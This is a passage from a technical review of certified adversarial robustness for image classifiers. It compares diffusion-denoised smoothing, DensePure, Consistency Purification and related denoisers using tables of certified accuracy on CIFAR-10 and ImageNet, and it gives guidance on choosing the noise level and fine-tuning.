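A fixed l2 radius allows less change per pixel in a larger image, so σ would have to grow with $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension, to keep the same protection per pixel. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) recounts Cohen and colleagues' argument that larger images can tolerate the extra noise. Averaging 7 × 7 blocks turns a 224 × 224 image into a 32 × 32 one and divides the noise by seven, so noise of 1.75 on the large image becomes 0.25 on the small one. In practice, ImageNet gets only part of this benefit. DDS loses almost 29 points of its classifier's 88.6% accuracy at noise level 1.0, probably because telling a thousand classes apart requires detail that averaging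 destroys.

The limit in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* applies only to methods that use the vote share alone. Methods that measure more about the base classifier can certify larger radii, but the paper describes one that computes many additional statistics and is 100 times slower.

### Setting sigma from a required radius

The ratio of σ to the required radius $r$ determines how many votes the correct label can lose. With 10,000 draws and a failure probability of 0.001, the limits are:

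| Noise level | Share of votes needed | Dissenting votes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| $r/3$ | 99.87% | 3 |
| $r/2$ | 97.7% | about 180 |
| $r$ | 84.1% | about 1,470 |

In Carlini and colleagues' results on both datasets, the best of the three noise levels was always the lowest one that could certify the radius at all. At every radius from 0.5 upwards, it lay between $r/3$ and $r/2$. They tested only levels a factor of two apart, so a finer search may find a better one. A defender can proceed as follows:

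1. Fix the l2 radius $r$, for pixels between 0 and 1 and at the resolution at which the system adds the noise. Also fix the number of draws.
2. Calculate the lowest usable noise level, which is $r/3.2$ for 10,000 draws and $r/3.8$ for 100,000.
3. Pick about five candidate levels between that minimum and $r$, most of them below $r/2$.
4. Run each candidate on a validation set with about 1,000 draws per image, and count the images whose correct label gets a share of at least $\Phi(r/\sigma)$. Levels near $r/3$ need more draws, because the required share is so close to 100%. Record clean accuracy as well, both overall and for each class.
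5. Discard the levels whose clean accuracy is too low for the application, and choose the one with the most certified images among the rest. If none is left, accept a smaller radius or try a two-level cascade or a certified choice of σ.
6. Certify a separate test set at the chosen level with the full number of draws, and report the results at every radius for that one system.

On ImageNet with 10,000 draws, the smallest noise level that can certify a radius of 1.0 is 0.31. Noise level 0.5 gives 54.3% certified and 77.1% clean accuracy at that radius, and level 1.0 is worse on both. A defender who needs 80% clean accuracy has to look between 0.31 and 0.5, where clean accuracy should lie between 82.8% and 77.1% but certified accuracy is unknown until someone measures it.

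## Choosing how to denoise: one step, many steps or a distilled model

After choosing the noise level, the defender decides what the diffusion model returns for each noisy copy. DDS uses the posterior mean, which takes one network evaluation but blurs the image. Later methods return sharper images, either by running a longer reverse process or by training a new network to imitate one. The certificate stays valid with any of these methods because they all use only the noisy copy. They differ in how many votes the correct label gets and in how much computation each vote takes.

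| Method | What it returns | Same result on every run | Network evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | Posterior mean, faithful but blurred | Yes | 1 |
| Stochastic reverse process | Posterior sample, sharp but possibly of another class | No | About 10 to several hundred |
| Probability-flow ODE | One sharp image | Yes | 35 with the sampler described below |
| Distilled model | Approximation of the ODE's image | Yes | 1 |

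### A dataset of two points

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Purification*, compare the posterior mean with the ODE on a dataset of just two equally common "images", each a single number, at −1 and +1. Adding noise of size $t$ to one of them gives a noisy value $x$. The posterior mean is then

$$\mathbb E[\text{image}\mid x]=\tanh\!\big(x/t^2\big),$$

and the ODE is

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{x-\tanh(x/t^2)}{t}.$$

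As $t$ falls to zero, the ODE moves $x$ towards the current posterior mean, which gets closer to −1 or +1 as the noise shrinks. A trajectory that starts at zero stays there, and no other trajectory can cross it. Every other starting value therefore ends at the nearer of the two images, +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative.

For $t=1$ and $x=0.3$, the posterior mean is 0.29 and the ODE returns +1. A posterior sample would be +1 with 65% probability and −1 with 35% probability.

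Li, Chen and colleagues prefer the ODE because its output is always a real image, whereas at high noise the posterior mean lies near zero, where a classifier's prediction may be uncertain. But a classifier with its threshold at zero gives a posterior mean of 0.29 the same label as an ODE output of +1. For the image at +1, the correct label therefore gets 84.1% of the votes with either the ODE or the posterior mean, and the certified radius is 1.0 with unlimited draws.

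The ODE has an advantage only if the classifier makes mistakes on blurred inputs. Suppose the classifier recognises the image at +1 only when it receives a value above 0.5. With the posterior mean, the correct label's share falls to 67.4% and the certified radius to 0.45. The ODE always outputs −1 or +1, so its share and radius do not change.

Posterior samples do worse than the ODE here, even with a perfect classifier. Drawing one sample per noisy copy gives the correct label only 77.5% of the votes and a certified radius of 0.76, because some samples come from the less probable image.

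The ODE can also do slightly worse than the mean. Suppose 90% of the data lies at −1 and 10% at +1. The ODE preserves these proportions, so at $t=1$ it sends the highest 10% of noisy values, those above 0.72, to +1. The posterior mean is positive only above 1.10, where +1 is the more probable image. With a threshold at zero, the mean gives the right label for 93.0% of noisy values and the ODE for 92.2%. A sharp, realistic image is easier for an ordinary classifier to handle, but it does not contain more information about the label.

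### One step against many on real images

Carlini and colleagues argue for stopping after one step because the denoiser's first evaluation already has access to all the information the noisy image contains about the original. Each further step of the stochastic reverse process adds noise, which can only destroy information, and the denoiser has to make part of the classification decision itself when it fills in missing detail. The argument is correct about information, but an off-the-shelf classifier may be unable to use the information left in a blurred image. The argument also does not cover the ODE, which adds no noise and is reversible in its exact form.

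Their evidence against the full stochastic process was mainly a set of example pictures. Shpilevskiy and colleagues later measured the effect on 250 ImageNet images, using a schedule of 20 evenly spaced steps. The figures are the shares of images that each system classified correctly without abstaining:

| Noise level (ImageNet) | One-shot | One sample per noisy copy | Five samples and a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
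| 1.0 | 62.0% | 57.6% | 61.6% |
| 1.5 | 38.4% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| 2.0 | 26.8% | 25.6% | 31.2% |

They attribute the differences to variance, since extra stochastic steps scatter the labels and voting reduces that scatter. The evidence that extra steps scatter the labels is thin. Compared with one-shot denoising, single samples did worse by 11 images at noise level 1.0, better by 4 at 1.5 and worse by 3 at 2.0, and each figure has a standard error of about three points, or seven or eight images. Voting over five samples helped at every level, by 10 to 14 images.

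Carlini and colleagues also tested a deterministic sampler, which Karras and colleagues had published in 2022 under the name EDM. It solves the probability-flow ODE in 18 steps, with 35 network evaluations in total. To use it as a denoiser, Carlini and colleagues started it at the noise level of the smoothed image instead of at pure noise. They then measured how many single noisy copies of CIFAR-10 images each classifier labelled correctly, averaged over five runs:

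| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | Method | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | One-shot | 81.3% | 64.0% | 35.8% |
| Wide-ResNet | EDM sampler | 85.0% | 73.0% | 53.8% |
| ViT | One-shot | 84.9% | 71.6% | 50.8% |
| ViT | EDM sampler | 86.1% | 73.1% | 54.0% |

At noise level 1.0, the EDM sampler adds 18.0 points for the Wide-ResNet but 3.2 for the ViT. With one-shot denoising, the ViT is 15 points better than the Wide-ResNet, while with the EDM sampler the two are almost equal at the higher noise levels. We would expect this from the two-point example if the Wide-ResNet classifies blurred images poorly and the ViT classifies them well. On sharp images, both classifiers make about the same number of mistakes, and most of these are probably cases where the purified image shows the wrong class.

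These accuracies are for single noisy copies, and Carlini and colleagues give no certified accuracy for this sampler. An average of 53.8% could mean that some images nearly always get the right label and others almost never do, or that every image gets it about half the time. Only images that nearly always get the right label can have large certified radii. The EDM project also released newly trained networks, so part of the gain may come from a better network rather than the sampler. The results for Consistency Purification help separate the two effects.

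### Why a denoiser should see every noise level

One-shot denoising uses a diffusion model at a single noise level, so training it on all the others looks wasteful. To find out whether it is, Carlini and colleagues trained seven models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise. They used each as a one-shot denoiser in front of the same ViT, which had not been adapted to any of them:

| Noise levels in training | Tested at 0.25 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 1.0 |
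|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 only | 79.0% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| 0.5 only | 14.5% | 60.1% | 15.4% |
| 1.0 only | 13.9% | 13.5% | 35.5% |
| 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 | 81.6% | 68.1% | 43.0% |
| 0 to 0.25 | 84.5% | 14.5% | 9.9% |
| 0 to 1.0 | 84.0% | 71.6% | 46.0% |
| Full range (standard training) | 85.5% | 72.3% | 44.8% |

A denoiser trained in the standard way, across many noise levels, beats one trained only at the test level by 6.5 points at noise level 0.25, by 12.2 at 0.5 and by 9.3 at 1.0. In theory, both should return the same posterior mean at the test level, since both minimise squared error. The difference must therefore come from imperfect training on a limited set of images. A plausible reason is that training at one noise level teaches the network features that also help at others, though Carlini and colleagues do not test this.

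These results also suggest why DDS did so much better than the denoised smoothing of Salman and colleagues, who trained a separate denoiser for each noise level. An ordinary diffusion model is a better starting point for a one-shot system than a specialized denoiser. The one exception in the table is at noise level 1.0, where training on noise levels from 0 to 1.0 was 1.2 points better than training on the full range.

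The low figures elsewhere in the table show why the timestep matters. When the denoiser was not trained on the noise level in its input, the ViT's accuracy is 10% to 16%, compared with 10% for guessing.

### DensePure: voting over posterior samples

*DensePure* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) returns to the stochastic reverse process and deals with its randomness by voting. For each noisy copy, it runs the reverse process $K=40$ times with different random seeds, classifies the 40 results and keeps the most frequent label, which counts as one vote in the certification procedure. It shortens the reverse process to $b=10$ evenly spaced steps, so each noisy copy takes 400 network evaluations instead of one.

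There are thus two nested votes. The inner vote chooses a label for each noisy copy, and the outer vote counts these labels over 10,000 or 100,000 copies. Only the outer count is used in the radius formula.

#### What the samples look like

Their first theorem describes the images that an exact reverse process would return from an input $x_a$ (after rescaling it for the model):

$$P(\text{purified image}=x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|x-x_a\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

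This is Bayes' rule. The factor $p(x)$ is the density of clean images, so purification can produce only realistic images. The exponential factor gives more weight to images close to the input, and a higher noise level $\sigma$ weakens this effect. If the images near $x_a$ that are common in the data mostly have the correct label, most purified samples will too.

The theorem justifies the inner vote better than Xiao and colleagues do. Suppose that, given some noisy image, the posterior probability is 60% for cats and 40% for dogs, and that the classifier is always right on sharp images. A single sample gives the more probable answer 60% of the time, a vote over five samples 68% of the time, and a vote over 40 about 90% of the time. With enough samples, the vote always returns the most probable class given the noisy image. No other method can be right more often on average, so an exact diffusion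 model and a perfect classifier, with enough samples in the vote, would reach the ceiling $A(\sigma)$ from the previous section.

Voting also makes mistakes more consistent. If the true class has only 40% of the posterior, a single sample produces it 40% of the time, but a vote over many samples almost never does. Shpilevskiy and colleagues observed something similar at noise level 1.5, where five votes raised the share of images classified correctly without abstention but lowered clean accuracy from 58.0% to 55.2%. They suggest that voting strengthens the correct label on easy images and a wrong one on hard images.

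#### The region of correct answers

The second theorem concerns a simplified purifier that always returns the single most probable clean image. Take an image $x_0$ with the correct label and an image $x'$ with a different label. The purifier prefers $x_0$ to $x'$ whenever

$$(x_a-x_0)\cdot(x'-x_0)<\sigma^2\log\frac{p(x_0)}{p(x')}+\frac{\|x'-x_0\|^2}{2}.$$

The inputs that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a flat boundary between the two images. If the images are equally common, the boundary is halfway between them. Otherwise it moves towards the rarer one, and further at higher noise. For two images 4 units apart at noise level 1.0, the boundary is 2 units from $x_0$ when the images are equally common, 2.58 units when $x_0$ is ten times as common as $x'$, and 1.42 units when $x'$ is ten times as common as $x_0$. At noise level 0.5, the distances in the two unequal cases are 2.14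 and 1.86 units.

An input that meets the condition for every wrongly labelled $x'$ lies in an intersection of half-spaces, which is a convex region around $x_0$. Every other image with the correct label has such a region too. An input is purified to an image with the correct label exactly when it lies in at least one of these regions, so the full robust region is their union. For example, an input near one cat image may be purified into a different cat and still get the right label. Where regions of the same class touch, the nearest misclassified input can be farther from $x_0$ than the nearest edge of $x_0$'s own region.

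Xiao and colleagues compute their certificates with the ordinary smoothing formula, not from this geometry. A geometric certificate would require finding the largest ball inside a union of convex regions, which is a hard optimisation problem, and evaluating $p(x)$ exactly, which nobody can do for photographs.

The simplified purifier can also lead to a different label from the vote. If a single cat image has 1% of the posterior and a thousand slightly different dog images split the other 99% evenly, the most probable image is the cat, but nearly every sample is a dog. The theorem therefore shows that a high density of correctly labelled images and a large distance from other classes help, but it does not predict DensePure's accuracy.

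#### Results and ablations

DensePure uses the same networks as DDS. Xiao and colleagues ran both methods on 500 ImageNet images with 10,000 draws each:

| Noise level (ImageNet) | Method | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | DDS | 82.0% | 74.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | DensePure | 84.0% | 77.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | DDS | 77.2% | 71.8% | 59.8% | 47.0% | 0 | 0 |
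| 0.5 | DensePure | 80.2% | 75.6% | 67.0% | 54.6% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | DDS | 64.6% | 57.8% | 49.2% | 40.6% | 31.0% | 19.0% |
| 1.0 | DensePure | 67.8% | 61.4% | 55.6% | 50.0% | 42.2% | 25.8% |

At each noise level, DensePure's lead is larger at most of the higher radii than in clean accuracy. At noise level 1.0, it leads by 3.2 points in clean accuracy and by 11.2 points at radius 2.0. Certifying a larger radius requires a more lopsided outer vote, and the inner vote helps most there because it removes occasional wrong labels from images that are usually classified correctly.

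On CIFAR-10, DensePure raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 56.2% to 64.6% and at radius 1.0 from 31.0% to 37.4%. Its clean accuracy was 0.4 and 0.6 points lower than that of DDS at noise levels 0.25 and 0.5, but 5.6 points higher at 1.0.

In an ablation, Xiao and colleagues found that more steps raised certified accuracy with the vote but, to their surprise, lowered it without the vote. They guess that extra steps improve the picture but also add randomness, which makes the result more likely to land in the wrong class. The two-point example shows the same pattern, where using single samples gives 77.5% of the votes, compared with 84.1% using either the mean or a long vote. Running a stochastic sampler once per noisy copy therefore uses more computation than one-shot denoising and may well certify fewer images.

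Certified accuracy rose with the number of samples up to about 40 samples, then levelled off. Xiao and colleagues also mention a setting that needs less computation, with 10 samples of two steps each (20 evaluations per noisy copy), and say it gives nontrivial certified accuracy.

The DensePure paper also tests classifiers that had not trained on a larger dataset. With a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.25, DensePure raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 66% to 77%, a gain of 11 points, compared with 2.8 for the ViT. At radius 0.75, the gains were 13 points for the Wide-ResNet and 8.8 for the ViT. All the Wide-ResNet figures are whole percentages, which suggests a test set of about 100 images, so the exact differences are unreliable. As in the EDM results, though, the classifier that copes worse with blur gains more from sharp images.

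### Consistency Purification: the ODE in one evaluation

The ODE needs no inner vote because it returns the same image every time, but it still takes many evaluations. Li, Chen and colleagues remove most of that cost with a consistency model, which is a network trained to jump from any point on an ODE trajectory straight to the clean end. Its defining property is

$$D(x_t,t)=D(x_{t'},t')$$

for any two points on the same trajectory. In the version they use, the trainer distils the network from an existing diffusion model. The diffusion model supplies neighbouring points on a trajectory, and the new network learns to give them the same output. After training, it needs only one evaluation per noisy copy, like DDS.

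When pixels are on the model's scale, its time variable equals the noise level, so to purify an input $x$ the defender only has to add noise of size $\sigma$ and compute $D(x+\sigma\epsilon,\sigma)$. A distilled model is trained only at a fixed list of times, so Li, Chen and colleagues use the one nearest to $\sigma$.

#### Fine-tuning for the same content

The ODE matches only the overall distribution of clean images, so a purified image may not resemble its original. Li, Chen and colleagues therefore fine-tune the consistency model by adding noise to training images, purifying them and minimising the difference from the originals. They measure that difference with LPIPS, which compares a pretrained vision network's activations on the two images, so small shifts in texture count less than changes in content.

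They also tried ordinary pixel distances as the loss, on CIFAR-10. FID is a statistic for comparing two sets of images, where lower values mean that the purified images look more like clean ones:

| Fine-tuning loss | FID at σ = 0.25 | FID at σ = 0.5 | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 155.3 | 59.8% | 33.2% |
| l1 distance | 96.8 | 205.7 | 59.6% | 31.4% |
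| l2 distance | 102.1 | 214.8 | 59.8% | 33.4% |
| LPIPS | 20.5 | 100.9 | 62.4% | 35.4% |

Li, Chen and colleagues take this as support for keeping purified images realistic, but the first and third rows do not fit that explanation. Fine-tuning with the l2 distance made the images much less realistic, presumably because it pulls them back towards a blurred average, yet certified accuracy stayed the same. The classifier is a ViT, which handles blur well. LPIPS may instead help because it trains the purifier to preserve the features that a vision network responds to.

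The noise levels used in fine-tuning mattered about as much as the loss. Sampling only 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 gave 62.4% certified accuracy at radius 0.5, while sampling the whole range from 0 to 1 gave 59.8%, no better than no fine-tuning. This seems to contradict the finding that a denoiser should train on many noise levels. The results may differ because the consistency model had already learnt the whole range before fine-tuning, so it could then specialise in a few levels.

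#### The transport bound

Li, Chen and colleagues also offer a theorem. Define the transport $T$ of a purifier as the average distance between an image and its purified version. Then for any distance $r$,

$$P\big(\|x-\hat x\|>r\big)\le\frac{T}{r}.$$

If the average distance is 2, for example, at most a quarter of purified images can lie more than 8 units from their originals. This bound follows from Markov's inequality, which holds for any non-negative quantity, so it applies to every purifier, not just the consistency model. It also does not guarantee the correct label, because a purified image can stay within $r$ of the original and still be on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

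The bound favours one-shot denoising if it is used to choose a purifier. One-shot denoising estimates the posterior mean, which minimises the expected squared distance to the clean image and, in thousands of dimensions, usually comes close to minimising the average distance too. Li, Chen and colleagues nevertheless measured a shorter average distance for their consistency model than for the one-shot denoiser from DDS, most likely because the older diffusion model's output is some way from the true posterior mean. If so, the result is evidence for a better network rather than for the ODE.

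#### Separating the network from the method

The main CIFAR-10 experiment supports that reading, because it includes two baselines that use the EDM network from which the consistency model comes. All the systems use the same ViT and 500 test images, with 10,000 draws per image. Each entry is the best result over three noise levels:

| Purifier (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
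|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, older network (DDS) | 87.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| One-shot, EDM network | 87.4% | 76.2% | 58.8% | 40.8% | 32.4% |
| ODE, EDM network | 89.6% | 77.0% | 60.4% | 42.6% | 34.0% |
| Consistency model | 90.4% | 77.2% | 59.8% | 42.8% | 33.2% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 90.2% | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |

At radius 0.5, replacing the diffusion network adds 3.2 points without any change of method. Solving the ODE instead of using the posterior mean, which is the change the theory is about, adds another 1.6 points, or eight images out of 500. Distilling the ODE into one evaluation loses 0.6 points, or three images, which is well within chance, and removes nearly all of the ODE's extra computation. Fine-tuning then adds 2.6 points, so the change to the ODE gives the smallest of the three gains.

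The remaining experiment used ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels. No public consistency model without class labels existed for it, so Li, Chen and colleagues adapted one that required them and trained it for another 120,000 steps. With low noise levels of 0.05 to 0.25, they compared it with one-shot denoising on 100 images:

| Purifier (ImageNet-64) | Clean | Radius 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
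|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 53% | 32% | 15% | 7% |
| Consistency model | 61% | 34% | 19% | 13% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 69% | 35% | 21% | 16% |

With 100 images, the standard error of a figure near 35% is almost five points, so the three-point gain at radius 0.15 could easily be due to chance. The 16-point gain in clean accuracy is more convincing. Li, Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to train a consistency model for full-size ImageNet, so their method has no result there to compare with DensePure's.

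### The baseline that changed

The gains on CIFAR-10 look large partly because the later papers measured a weaker DDS than the original one. These are the results with the ViT, again with the best noise level for each radius:

| System (CIFAR-10) | Images | Draws | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original | 10,000 | 100,000 | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| DDS, rerun for DensePure | 500 | 100,000 | 73.8% | 56.2% | 41.6% | 31.0% |
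| DensePure | 500 | 100,000 | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| DDS, rerun for Consistency Purification | 500 | 10,000 | 73.6% | 55.6% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | 500 | 10,000 | 79.4% | 62.4% | 43.8% | 35.4% |

At radius 0.5, DensePure scores 8.4 points higher than the DDS rerun in its paper, but only 1.6 points higher than the original DDS result. The fine-tuned consistency model scores 6.8 points higher than the DDS rerun in its paper and 0.6 points lower than the original DDS result.

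With 500 images and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is 2.2 points and the 95% interval is about ±4.3 points, so neither new method is distinguishable from the original DDS at this radius. The reruns, however, are more than three standard errors below the original DDS, a gap that a random choice of 500 images would produce only about once or twice in a thousand tries.

The number of draws explains little of the gap between the original result and the reruns. A radius of 0.5 at noise level 0.25 requires about 98.2% of the votes with 10,000 draws and 97.9% with 100,000, which means few images fall between the two thresholds. The rerun for DensePure also used 100,000 draws and was still nearly seven points below the original. Clean accuracy hardly differs, at 88.1% in the original and 88.0% and 87.6% in the reruns. The software, the image resizing or the choice of test images may be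 responsible, but none of the papers identifies the cause.

The true size of the gains depends on the cause. If the 500 images are unusually hard, or a shared component such as the classifier works less well in the reruns, DensePure would also do better on the original setup and keep most of its lead. If the problem affects only the one-shot baseline, much of the lead at radius 0.5 would disappear. Each new method probably does beat the version of DDS that its designers ran, because comparing methods on the same images removes most of the sampling error.

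The evidence for DensePure's advantage is stronger at larger radii. DensePure is about five points ahead of the original DDS at radii 0.75 and 1.0, or a little over two standard errors. The fine-tuned consistency model is 3.3 points ahead at radius 1.0, which is only about one and a half standard errors.

On ImageNet, Xiao and colleagues' rerun of DDS gave 74.0% at radius 0.5 and 47.0% at radius 1.5, higher than the 71.1% and 38.1% that Carlini and colleagues originally measured on 1,000 images. DensePure did better than both, with 77.8% and 54.6%. At radius 2.0 it reached 42.2%, compared with 31.0% in the rerun and 29.5% in the original, a lead of 56 images in 500 over the rerun. This is the best evidence that many steps with a vote can certify more images than one step.

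A full-size rerun with the original DDS code would resolve the CIFAR-10 question. Testing the consistency model this way would take about as many network evaluations as the original DDS experiment, while DensePure would need 40 million diffusion-model evaluations per image.

### A pilot test before committing

A defender can use a small test to check whether sharper images improve a particular classifier's accuracy. The defender makes one noisy copy of each of 1,000 validation images at the chosen noise level, then denoises each copy once with the one-shot estimate and once with the ODE, using the same diffusion network, and compares the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. At 36 network evaluations per copy, the test takes 36,000 evaluations, fewer than a single CIFAR-10 certificate with 100,000 draws.

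A gap of one or two points, like the ViT's at noise levels 0.25 and 0.5, leaves little for an ODE or a distilled model to gain, so one-shot denoising is the sensible choice. A gap as wide as the Wide-ResNet's 18 points means that blur is causing many of the errors. The defender can use a distilled model if one exists for the dataset, or fine-tune the classifier on denoised images so that it learns to handle the blur. The test does not measure what DensePure's inner vote could add, so someone who needs large radii and has the compute should also try a short vote, such as the 10 samples of two steps each.

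### Newer denoisers

2025 research on certified robustness still builds on DDS and its single-shot denoiser. Examples include the input-dependent system of Sun and colleagues and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) still uses a single evaluation but does not produce a clean image. It trains one model to give consistent representations to noisy and clean points on the same diffusion trajectory, and the model predicts the label directly from these representations. The paper claims better certified performance than classical randomised smoothing, with a fraction of the computation that diffusion-based methods need. Because the model produces no image, it avoids the choice between blur and invented detail, but it cannot be paired with an off-the-shelf classifier.

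Other groups have replaced the diffusion model with flow matching, which trains a network to move samples from one distribution to another along straight lines. *FlowPure* (Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes two such purifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One maps attacked images directly to clean ones, and the other adds Gaussian noise first, like DiffPure. *FMVP* (2026) applies flow matching to video and masks part of the input. It works best when it masks 50% to 60%. Both papers measure accuracy under attack, not certified accuracy. Collaert and colleagues found that all the purifiers they tested, including their own, struggled against an attacker with full access.

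A flow-matching model trained from Gaussian noise could nevertheless take the diffusion model's place in DDS. It learns the average direction $v$ from noise $\epsilon$ to image $x$ along the line $x_t=(1-t)\epsilon+t\,x$, so its one-shot estimate is

$$\hat x=x_t+(1-t)\,v(x_t,t).$$

Dividing $x_t$ by $t$ gives the image plus noise of size $(1-t)/t$. Setting this size equal to the smoothing noise $\sigma$, measured on the model's pixel scale, gives the matching time $t=1/(1+\sigma)$.

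Like DiffPure, the Gaussian version of FlowPure meets the structural condition for a certificate. Its standard setting of $t=0.85$ corresponds to a noise level of 0.18 for pixels between 0 and 1. With 10,000 draws, the usual formula could certify radii up to 0.56 without any change to the purifier.

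## Fitting the classifier and the purifier to each other

In DDS, a classifier trained on clean photographs has to label denoised ones. These are blurred and sometimes contain traces of the wrong object, so the classifier makes mistakes it would not make on the originals. Defenders can reduce this mismatch by retraining the classifier or the denoiser, or by adding a little noise back before classification.

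### What the classifier receives

Any error in the predicted noise reappears in the denoised image, in proportion to the noise level. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* attributes the mismatch to this error. The mismatch is a covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels stays the same. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between the original and denoised versions grew with the noise level, in both l2 and LPIPS.

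The paper attributes the shift to diffusion models misestimating the noise. A better denoiser can reduce the shift but not eliminate it, because even the exact posterior mean has some error.

Carlini and colleagues' Wide-ResNet correctly labels 95.2% of clean CIFAR-10 images, but only 64.0% of single denoised copies at noise level 0.5. Their ViT drops from 97.9% to 71.6%. Part of each drop occurs because the noise destroys information that no classifier can recover. The rest comes from the mismatch between the classifier and the denoised images, and retraining gives a rough estimate of that part.

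Carlini and colleagues say the ViT does better because it is more robust to the shift, but their experiment cannot isolate the source of that robustness. The ViT differs from the Wide-ResNet in architecture, has 87 million parameters rather than 36 million, and was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which is far larger and more varied than CIFAR-10. That variety may make the ViT less dependent on fine texture. The ViT also takes 224 × 224 inputs, so it learnt CIFAR-10 from 32 × 32 pictures that were blurry from being enlarged.

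### Fine-tuning the classifier

The simplest remedy is to train the classifier on what it will actually receive. For each labelled training image, the defender adds noise at the chosen level, denoises once, and trains the classifier on the result with the original label. The denoiser stays fixed. The loss is

$$\mathbb E\big[-\log f_\phi(\hat x(\epsilon))_y\big],$$

where $f_\phi(\cdot)_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. By Jensen's inequality, this is an upper bound on the loss of the classifier's average prediction over the noise, so lowering it should also help the smoothed classifier.

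Carlini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. Results up to radius 0.75 use noise level 0.25, and the last column uses 0.5:

| Classifier (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 83.8% | 70.6% | 55.7% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| Wide-ResNet, fine-tuned | 85.9% | 76.7% | 63.8% | 49.5% | 36.4% |
| ViT | 88.1% | 76.7% | 63.0% | 45.3% | 32.1% |
| ViT, fine-tuned | 91.2% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |

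Fine-tuning raises the Wide-ResNet's clean accuracy by 2.1 points but its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 by 8.1 points. Certifying an image at that radius requires about 98% of the votes, and the mismatch had mostly reduced the correct label's share on images where it already had the majority. At noise level 1.0, fine-tuning raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 13.6% to 29.9%, though noise level 0.5 is still the better choice for that radius.

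Fine-tuning needs labelled images and access to the classifier's weights. It also adapts the classifier to one noise level, so a defender who changes σ may have to repeat it. Carlini and colleagues call the extra compute negligible compared with training the two networks, while Zhang and colleagues consider fine-tuning quite compute-intensive on ImageNet, where every training image has to go through a large denoiser. One pass over ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes as many denoiser evaluations as certifying 128 photographs with 10,000 draws each. Certifying 1,000 test photographs therefore takes as much denoising as almost eight passes.

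The classifier can also be adapted with less training. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) retrains a whole ViT for CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet it retrains only the final classification layer and adapts the rest with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

### Fine-tuning the denoiser

Jeong and Shin keep the classifier fixed and fine-tune the diffusion model, a method they call diffusion calibration. The method needs labelled images. It also needs the classifier's weights, because the training signal passes back through the classifier to the diffusion model.

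Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the classifier's probabilities for two denoised copies of one image, and let $e_y$ be the vector with 1 for the correct label and 0 elsewhere. Calibration adds two losses to the usual denoising loss:

- The Brier loss, $\|p-e_y\|^2$, pulls the prediction towards the correct label. It applies only when the prediction is already correct or the classifier is unsure.
- The anti-consistency loss, $\|p_2\|^2$, applies when both copies get the same wrong label. It is smallest when all labels are equally probable, so it flattens the second prediction.

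When the classifier is confidently wrong, the denoiser has often produced a realistic picture of another class. Training the classifier to give that picture its original label could make it less accurate on real images of the other class. Jeong and Shin instead try to make the wrong votes disagree with one another, so that the system abstains. A further term in their formula is meant to keep $p_1$ from changing, but its gradient is always zero, so it has no effect on training.

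On CIFAR-10 at noise level 0.5, calibration raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.6% to 53.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged. At noise level 1.0, it raised clean accuracy from 48.6% to 52.6% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 21.9% to 24.9%. But when Jeong and Shin used the ordinary classifier's prediction wherever the smoothed one abstained, calibration at noise level 1.0 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind, from 73.0% to 60.9%. This may be because the calibrated system abstains less often, so fewer images go to the more accurate ordinary classifier.

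They also compared tuning the denoiser, the classifier or both:

| Tuned part (CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5) | Clean | Radius 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 75.3% | 50.6% | 39.3% | 31.0% | 22.9% |
| Denoiser | 75.1% | 53.3% | 42.1% | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| Classifier | 76.0% | 52.7% | 42.1% | 32.4% | 24.4% |
| Both | 75.2% | 53.5% | 43.8% | 32.5% | 25.8% |

Tuning either the classifier or the denoiser gives nearly the same result, and tuning both adds little, so the two methods seem to correct mostly the same errors. The choice then depends on which part is easier to tune. Jeong and Shin recommend the denoiser because retraining a large classifier can take too much compute. That makes sense on CIFAR-10, where their denoiser has 50 million parameters, but less sense on ImageNet, where it has 552 million, over six times as many as their classifier.

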